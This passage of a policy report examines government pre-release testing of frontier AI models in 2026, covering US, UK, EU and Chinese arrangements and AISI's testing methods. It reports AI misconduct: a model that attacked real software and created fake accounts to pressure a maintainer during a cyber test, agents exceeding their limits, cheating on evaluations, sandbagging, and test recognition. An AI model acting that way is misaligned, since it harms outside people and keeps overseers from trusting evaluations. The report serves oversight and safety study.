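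The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the scheme. It would miss important models if a major developer declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also make those systems an attractive target for attackers. Trump provided no new money for the work. Of these weaknesses, the time limit seems the hardest to fix, because the companies' support depended partly on it.

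### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, the administration went through it at the White House with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller firms. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that the text was final, because participants discussed holding another event about it.

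The White House has not published the framework, so what is known about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. According to its sources, a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the executive order and might include biological weapons, but the sources did not make this clear.

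The framework reportedly includes these rules for the 30-day review:

- Several administration officials, not a single agency, carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Employees have limited access to the model during the review.
- Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will release.

Axios does not specify whose employees the third rule covers. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would be a substantial concession, because companies use their unreleased models internally, including for research, and losing access to the newest one for a month would set them back. It would also extend government influence to the period when only the developer can use a powerful model, which earlier proposals for AI regulation mostly ignored.

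The rule about near-final versions addresses a question GovAI had raised about the 2023 commitments. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a near-final version, but the company then has less time to correct a serious fault, especially one that would require retraining.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This is a strange gap for safety, because early testing is most valuable for open models, which developers cannot recall once released. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Excluding those probably makes little practical difference, since Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to volunteer a model for NSA review. Excluding American open-weight models matters more, because their developers might have taken part.

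The exclusion lets those developers avoid a month of review and the security rules that go with it, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had already argued that open models increase competition and improve cyber defence, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. Many companies with less advanced closed models also appear to fall outside the framework.

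After the meeting, the administration still had not named the trusted partners or made clear whether foreign governments could be among them. It also had not put any one office in charge of AI oversight, which Gao says Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead jointly.

Meanwhile, companies gave the government early access without waiting for the framework. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal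 controls. Like the commitments of July 2023, it relies on the companies to regulate themselves.

### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) organises the policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

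Under "adoption" in NSPM-11, Trump wanted security staff to have the best frontier models "without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. Trump did not explicitly ask for unreleased models. An agency that has just tested one under Executive Order 14409 could still ask to buy it, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not discourage this.

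The memorandum's most contentious passage, under "assurance", requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend, without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes this as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying such a system without prior approval. The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits a company may put on military use of its models.

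This rule conflicts with how companies normally supply AI, because they adjust filters, replace versions and cut off customers who break their terms. To comply fully, a company might have to install a copy on government machines and give up any way to switch it off. The government understandably wants this because a commander cannot rely on a system that a supplier might withdraw during an operation. But a company that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would apparently need permission to fix it if the fix was material.

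Trump directed the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. They may do so "for default", meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. A single disagreement should not be enough, given the words "repeatedly" and "pattern", but the agencies judge what counts.

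Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship to continue. They must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Permitted grounds include urgent operations, sharing intelligence on threats, and "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop using a company's models and still test them. The need for a waiver also suggests that testing under a contract is otherwise at risk when a company disagrees with the government over how its models are used.

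#### What remains of NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's fact sheet called it an outdated document that had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Several testing duties disappeared with it:

- the US center's presidential mandate to test frontier models, including for autonomy
- the Energy Department's instructions and deadlines for classified nuclear tests
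- the pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks
- the annual reports to the president on what the tests had found

The center can continue its work under Lutnick's directions and its own agreements, but a future commerce secretary could end this without a presidential decision. Responsibility for testing models for nuclear risks is less clear, because neither Executive Order 14409 nor the public part of NSPM-11 assigns it to anyone. The Energy Department may continue that testing under its own legal powers or through TRAINS, but the public documents of June 2026 no longer give it a deadline.

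The phrase "associated guidance" also appears to cover Biden's companion framework, which specifically banned uses such as taking humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump replaced these bans with prohibitions on using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and required respect for the Constitution and privacy law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to such rights. The new bans are less specific, and the one on surveillance mostly repeats existing law. Trump also asked for a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems, an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex, all within 90 days. These could restore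 some of the detail.

NSPM-11 kept other parts of Biden's approach. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their staff use AI, and agencies must still test the systems they adopt. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, some classified. The NSA's AI Security Center would also help willing companies protect their models from theft, vet their staff and run joint red-team exercises. But most of the testing in NSPM-11 is meant to establish whether a system will work reliably and securely for the government, whereas testing under Biden's section 3.3 was meant to establish whether a model would endanger the public once released.

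Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the June documents. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in NSPM-11 from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which also covers the executive order, emphasises the demand for rigorous testing and the NSA's new role. The shift towards speed fits the military's own use of AI, although Biden had also pushed for faster adoption. The more cautious reading fits the treatment of private companies' models, which the administration had previously favoured regulating lightly.

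### 2024 and 2026 compared

The table sets the arrangements of late 2024 beside those of late 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | AI Safety Institute for most unclassified tests; NSA and Energy Department for classified ones | The US center, with evaluators from other agencies; NSA decides which models are covered |
| Dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological, autonomy | Cyber under EO 14409; cyber, biological and chemical as the center's stated focus |
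| Secrecy | Unclassified tests at the institute; classified tests mostly still planned | Classified cyber benchmark and threshold; center's agreements allow classified tests; August framework unpublished |
| Time allowed | None announced for the institute; 30 days for a first nuclear evaluation | None announced for the center; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under EO 14409 |
| Power over companies | Recommendations only; separate duty to report to the government until January 2025 | No licensing under EO 14409; a say in choosing trusted partners; loss of contracts under NSPM-11 |

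## Access for Britain, the European Union and other governments

American developers sell their models in most of the world, so other governments have their own reasons to examine them early. Britain has relied on the companies' consent for access. The European Union has a legal right of access, though mainly to models already on sale. China requires a government review before a company can offer a chatbot to the public.

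### The Bletchley pledge

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the leading developers and a group of governments, including the United States, agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. China signed the summit's general declaration on the risks of AI but did not join the agreement on testing.

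The pledge was a chair's statement, a non-binding summary of a discussion. The statement did not specify how early a company had to provide a model or what kind of access testers would get. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything like pre-release access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to satisfy every jurisdiction separately, and regarded the American institute as Meta's main partner.

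UK AISI's access had improved by the end of 2024, and later agreements combined testing with government use of AI. When Britain renamed the institute in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with it on evaluations, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. In the same statement, he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help British agencies improve public services. A memorandum between Britain and OpenAI that July also covered technical exchanges with the institute and the adoption of AI in government.

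### Money and staff, but no legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a government testing body. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

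None of this gives the institute a legal right to see a model, so a company can refuse it access without breaking the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a "power to stop".

The institute can instead offer free expert testing and a good reputation with other governments. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as increasingly delicate as calls for regulation grow. It has to stay useful to the companies while politicians consider whether to regulate them. The companies also support related British work. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new government biosecurity laboratory, which is more than the institute's new funding.

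### Two institutes, one test period

The American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024, under which their AI safety institutes would share information about models, align their methods and explore staff exchanges. The institutes also planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The memorandum gave neither institute a right of access to models, so each still needed the developer's agreement.

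The American and British institutes have either tested the same abilities separately or divided the testing between them. In late 2024, both examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software-development abilities, each using its own tests. This duplicates some work but lets each institute check the other's conclusions. For OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the American institute looked for ways an outsider could hijack the agent, while the British institute tried to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse.

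Both methods work best if the institutes have the model at the same time. Suppose a company has a finished model 30 days before launch. If the institutes test it in parallel, each gets 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20 days, the British get ten, and if the Americans take all 30, the British get none unless the company delays the launch. UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had little time to give up.

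### The "US first" request of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still testing Anthropic's most powerful models in the summer of 2026. In July, it discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a cyber evaluation (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

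Around the start of September, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. It can hardly have been the first if Politico's report about the company's early 2024 models was right, but it was a break with recent practice. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time.

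The decision caused fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the office made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI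 Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain.

The public evidence for these events varies in strength:

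| Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| UK AISI went without Mythos 5.1 | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it; Anthropic announced that only American organisations had the model |
| The White House asked for US tests first | Politico's report; an unnamed American official defended the policy and an unnamed British official confirmed the report |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's report that Anthropic appeared to have agreed; Anthropic declined to comment |
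| OpenAI withheld models | No confirmation; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph's report; Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Reuters no immediate comment |

The third row matters most for judging Anthropic. The company skipped the British test more than two weeks before the request became public, and the reports do not establish when officials first made the request. Anthropic referred to coordinating with the US government, which makes official pressure the most likely explanation, but it is unclear whether the company resisted, agreed readily or suggested the arrangement itself.

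The reports also disagree about how strong the pressure was. Stan describes a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. A request fits better with the voluntary system of Executive Order 14409. But the government had already used export controls against Anthropic that summer, so the company had reason to take a request seriously.

It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. If that is right, the institute could have tried the ordinary versions once they launched, but it would have lost the chance to report faults beforehand and perhaps to use versions with reduced safeguards.

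The reversal restored the earlier arrangement without making it more secure. Britain regained access through a minister's lobbying, and the White House could presumably make the same request about the next model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days after the Telegraph's report, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

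### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers that Britain lacks, and the Commission's AI Office does much of the work. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rules. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

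Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if those documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

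The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they do not provide for routine testing before release. The Act regulates models that developers place on the European market, and Article 92 is for investigating particular concerns. The AI Office normally gets only paperwork before a launch. Developers that sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, promise to submit a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. In some circumstances they can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

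British testers may therefore have access to a model while European officials are still waiting for a document. After release, the EU has more power, because a company must answer its orders but can ignore British findings. The American request of September 2026 did not directly conflict with the Act, partly because it concerned testing before release, when the EU was not normally entitled to the model. A conflict could still arise over paperwork. The code lets developers redact parts of their reports where national security law requires it, so the results of a classified American test might never reach the AI Office.

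### China and other governments

China has required a form of pre-release review since August 2023. Under its interim rules on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing companies' models by asking them large numbers of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

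The Chinese state has early access to models and control over their release, but its published rules mostly concern the content models produce for the public. The rules give little indication of whether officials systematically test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Chinese research institutes study these dangers, but it is not publicly known how much access the security services have to unreleased models.

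Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea have also set up AI safety institutes, but these mostly lack the British institute's regular early access. They can still test open-weight models after release, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Meta's Llama 3.1 in a 2024 joint exercise.

### Should one state test for everyone?

There are sound reasons for a developer's home government to test a model first. It has legal authority over the company, and the American government holds nuclear secrets that few other testers are allowed to see. A single review also takes less of the developer's time. The White House's stated reason has some merit too, because a model that finds unknown software weaknesses is most dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them.

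Allies benefit only partly when American agencies have early access to a new model. If those agencies use it to find and fix a flaw in a common operating system, British hospitals benefit once they install the update. They do not benefit from repairs to software that only American agencies use, and Britain's own specialised systems remain unexamined until someone in Britain has the model. Security leaders made a similar complaint about the export controls in June 2026, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. An ally may also wonder whether the NSA would disclose every weakness it found, since its work includes breaking into foreign systems.

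Concern about leaks is a weaker reason to exclude Britain, because a tester who uses a model through an interface never holds the weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, but that danger lies in the companies' own security. The July incident shows that a test can do damage if the tester's computers are poorly isolated. American developers have had similar accidents, so this is a reason to set security standards for testers of every nationality.

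The US center concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, while UK AISI still studies whether models can copy themselves, do their own AI research or evade human control. If only the United States tested models before release, no government might examine those dangers until the public had the model. The US government would also lose a second opinion from a larger institute, and customers everywhere would depend on tests by a government that wants American AI to dominate the market.

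Letting the United States test first would do allies little harm if it shared its findings and left them enough time for their own tests. Allies might even gain, because the developer would have fixed the model's worst faults before they received it. The trusted-partner stage of Executive Order 14409 is an obvious time for allies to run their tests, if the United States lets foreign governments take part.

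A British law could strengthen UK AISI's position by making early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not remove the American veto. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could launch late in Britain or not at all, and Britain is a much smaller market than the EU.

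## How a government tests an unreleased model

Any government testing an unreleased model has to fit the work into the short time between when the model is nearly finished and when it launches. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AISI published in October 2024, is one of the most detailed official descriptions of how to do this. The US center has published less about its procedure, but it tested two models jointly with AISI that autumn, so its steps are probably similar.

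### One test from start to finish

Much of the work happens before the model arrives. UK AISI designs its tests, has research directors and outside advisers review them, and drafts the report before anyone has seen a result. The plan sets out the tasks, the scoring, the people or models to compare with, and the kind of headline findings expected. This saves time and makes it harder for testers to pick the analysis that gives the most striking answer after seeing the results. They leave only the final prompts and settings open, because they have to adapt these to the model.

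Each test should start from a risk model, which is an account of how someone could use an AI's help to cause real harm. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should sound like one wrote them, and AISI suggests copying them from recordings of such people using AI. Ideally, testers also decide beforehand which scores would count as dangerous, which AISI described in 2024 as a longer-term goal.

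The developer then tells the government that a model is coming. UK AISI has focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power spent on training as a rough guide. The developer and the government agree on what access the testers will have, for how long, and who may know about it. UK AISI gives each company and each test its own code name, and only staff on a named list can see the details.

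Testers also want confidentiality. They may ask the developer not to log their prompts, which could otherwise end up in the training data for its next model. But without logs, the developer cannot easily check whether a tester is misusing the model.

Next, the testers receive the model. UK AISI wants both the version meant for the public and one without refusal training, and it wants to be able to switch off filters and fine-tune the model. It also wants regular talks with the company's engineers, who know best how to get the model to perform well and can share their own test results.

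Automated tests come first because they are quick and cover many subjects. If they produce a surprising or worrying result, the testers move to slower methods. In 2024, the institute was trying out three tiers:

| Tier | Work | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Prompts and tools adapted to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
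| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

If the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slow ones. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen.

In expert probing, specialists work with the model more naturally. They may follow the steps of a particular crime to see where the model helps, or start with a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This gives a deeper understanding than a question set but covers less, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

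Throughout the test, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results set only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. To raise that bound, testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings and build "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model use tools, manage files and recover from errors.

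Testers also need to repeat attempts. If a model can break into a certain system in one attempt out of ten, a single trial will miss this 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once. Scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the computing budget. According to a summary on AISI's *Blog*, the institute found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured ability and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

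Testers will also overestimate a model if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score it. UK AISI therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Testers interpret the scores by comparing them with those of earlier models and of people, either novices or experts depending on the risk. A comparison between models is fair only if testers put similar effort into each, which is difficult when one has been public for a year and the other arrived last week. Testers may also give partial credit for unfinished work, because if one model completes eight steps of a ten-step attack, the next might complete all ten.

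Finally, the testers report to the developer, ideally before launch. They may describe an attack that got past the safeguards, or a subject on which the model complied with harmful requests. They try to explain enough for the developer to trust the finding and fix the fault, without revealing their whole method. The developer then decides whether to launch the model, strengthen it or wait. The AI Security Institute says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

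### What the tests measure

#### Cyberattacks

The simplest test of a hacking agent is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a piece of data (the "flag") in a computer system and the model has to find it. A computer can score the result. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between branches of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is weak evidence that the model lacks skill in the others.

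A real intrusion involves many steps, so testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 that compared a new range with an existing one. Staff carried out 122 runs on the two ranges, using seven models. They switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the models open internet access, because a human attacker would have it.

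In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that solves a task through an unintended shortcut may get full marks without having the skill the test was designed to measure, so the institute checks the scores by analysing transcripts of what the models did.

#### Biological and chemical weapons

Directly testing whether a model can help someone cause mass harm would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes. They can ask a model hundreds of questions to see how well it gives instructions or solves laboratory problems. A second model often grades the answers using criteria written by experts, and testers check its grades against those of human specialists. This method is fast, but few real users ask a series of exam-style questions.

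An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Researchers compare participants who use AI with others who have only existing tools, such as internet search. To study the effect on amateurs, they would recruit novices and give them a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous project. These studies come closest to answering the question officials care about, but most take too long to run before a launch. Their main use is to show what score on a quick test should cause concern.

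AI models can pose biological risks beyond the advice they give. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will provide less protection.

#### Safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist deliberate attacks. Specialists try to defeat the refusal training and filters planned for release, and record what gets through and how much effort it took. The effort matters because a safeguard that delays an expert for days will stop many more people than one that fails in minutes.

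The findings are unusually easy to act on because the developer can fix a weakness and have the testers try again. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they were doing this work with the British and American testing bodies, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. UK AISI has since tested the monitors that companies use internally to watch their AI agents.

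#### Autonomy

Autonomy tests measure whether a model could act by itself in ways that people would struggle to control. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists abilities such as deceiving people and making copies of the model online. In 2025, the AI Security Institute built a benchmark to track early signs of self-replication.

A model may be able to do something harmful but have no tendency to do it, so testers study tendencies as well as abilities. In April 2026, UK AISI published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September, it reported on simulations that measured how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack a software supply chain without permission. Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities, because a small change in the instructions or setting may change what the model does.

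### When the test is classified

Governments have published much less about classified tests than about unclassified ones. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the unpublished August framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The basic steps are therefore probably the same, but secrecy slows most of them.

In classified testing, the model must run on an approved machine with suitable chips and software, and that machine may have no internet connection. If a second model grades the answers, it must also run on an approved machine. Testers must copy in or simulate any websites and tools an agent would normally use. Someone has to transfer a new copy every time the company changes the model, so classified testers are more likely to be working with an old version.

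Staffing is also harder. Few people with a security clearance have both expertise in weapons and experience with AI models. The developer's engineers could help with elicitation, but those without clearance would have to advise without seeing the questions the model got wrong. A low score might then reflect a poor setup rather than a lack of ability.

Testers can reduce the burden of classified testing by first asking unclassified substitute questions on the company's servers and saving the secret questions for models that do well. This works only if results on the substitutes predict results on the secret questions well, which cleared staff would have to check from time to time.

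#### What the developer may learn

In Executive Order 14409, the White House told officials to share their cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate". As of October 2024, UK AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that might affect national security.

Officials could brief a cleared employee in full, describe the problem in general terms or give only a verdict. A company told only that its model exceeds a secret threshold does not know what to fix. A general description may sometimes be enough. If officials say that a model gives too much help with one stage of weapons work, the company can restrict the whole subject, although the model will then refuse some harmless questions too. Classified tests can still produce useful feedback, as when the nuclear tests on Claude led to joint work on safeguards.

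Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the American cyber benchmark because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. That seems a practical way to check a secret test, though another review would take up some of the 30 days.

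#### The risk of theft

A government that tests many models may gather valuable material in one place. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Besides the weights, a spy might want the test records, which could reveal which model is best at a certain kind of attack and how to get it to carry out that attack. The same executive order also required officials to set up a clearinghouse to find and validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, so the government may hold details of many weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

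An isolated machine is hard to attack remotely, but isolation offers less protection against an employee stealing from it. The order's insider-risk requirements address that danger.

Leaving everything with the companies is risky too. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. But putting a copy in a government facility gives thieves a second target, and they could still steal the company's copy.

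### Practical difficulties

#### Too little time

Testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By UK AISI's estimates from 2024, that is barely enough time for the light tier of testing, including checking the results and writing a report.

The 30 days in the American order allow more testing, but still not a full investigation. If the light tests take four days and the standard ones 14, only 12 days remain for expert work that can take several weeks, and for the company to fix what the testers find. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. In this example, that limit would have passed before the standard tests were finished.

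Governments can save some time by running the tiers in parallel, though they will then spend money on slow tests that turn out to be unnecessary. They can also use better software, such as a tool released by UK AISI that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough.

#### A changing model

Even with more time for testing, the model may keep changing until its release. In 2024, UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on a similar "proxy" model available earlier, but did not yet know how to define "similar". A sensible compromise would be to start with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

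After launch, a company may add web search, let the model handle longer documents or allow customers to fine-tune it. Any of these changes could give users abilities that the testers never measured, even if the underlying model is the same.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in 2025, the evaluation company Apollo raised the concern that the model might have realised it was being tested. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously. The institute has also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

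Disguising a test from the model is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported putting an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and trying to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Classified tests may be even easier to recognise because they can involve detailed questions about nuclear weapons on a computer with no internet connection, which is rare in ordinary use.

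A model may behave better than usual if it knows it is being assessed, or take actions it would otherwise avoid if it thinks it is playing a game, so test results can be distorted in either direction. In the July 2026 exercise, agents targeted real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs, and UK AISI could not establish how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional.

#### Tests that escape control

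That exercise also showed how a realistic test can become dangerous. AISI blamed several faults in its own setup. The agents had open internet access and no specific instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The behaviour began on July 25, but staff had no system for watching the runs live and discovered it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour.

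The institute has since been adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. An isolated machine would have kept the agents away from the public, but the test would have been a poorer guide to what an attacker with an internet connection could do.

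## The case for early access

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so the officials responsible for public safety usually learn what a model can do from the company that sells it. Supporters of early access want officials to be able to find this out for themselves before a model is released. They disagree about which officials should have access, whether those officials should only test the model or also use it in their work, and whether a company may refuse.

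Some supporters of early access want a civilian body to measure the dangers. Others want security agencies and other defenders of important networks to have the model before attackers do. Still others want Congress to require access by law. Many people hold more than one of these views, and in 2026 OpenAI argued for all three.

### Oversight by a civilian body

The argument for oversight starts from a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model must choose between delaying its release and protecting revenue, and outsiders cannot easily check how thoroughly it looked. Chris Fall, the director of the US center, made the official case in a May 2026 statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*: "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI."

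*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a reason for early access that would hold even if every company were honest. Once a leading model has a new ability, cheaper, foreign and open-weight models soon have it too. Testing one unreleased American model therefore warns officials about many others that they cannot examine in advance or recall. If testers find that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, health officials can start preparing, however good the developer's own safeguards are.

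Egan and colleagues also expect that better information will prevent overreaction. They point to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back decades, and argue that officials who foresee a danger can write narrow rules for it.

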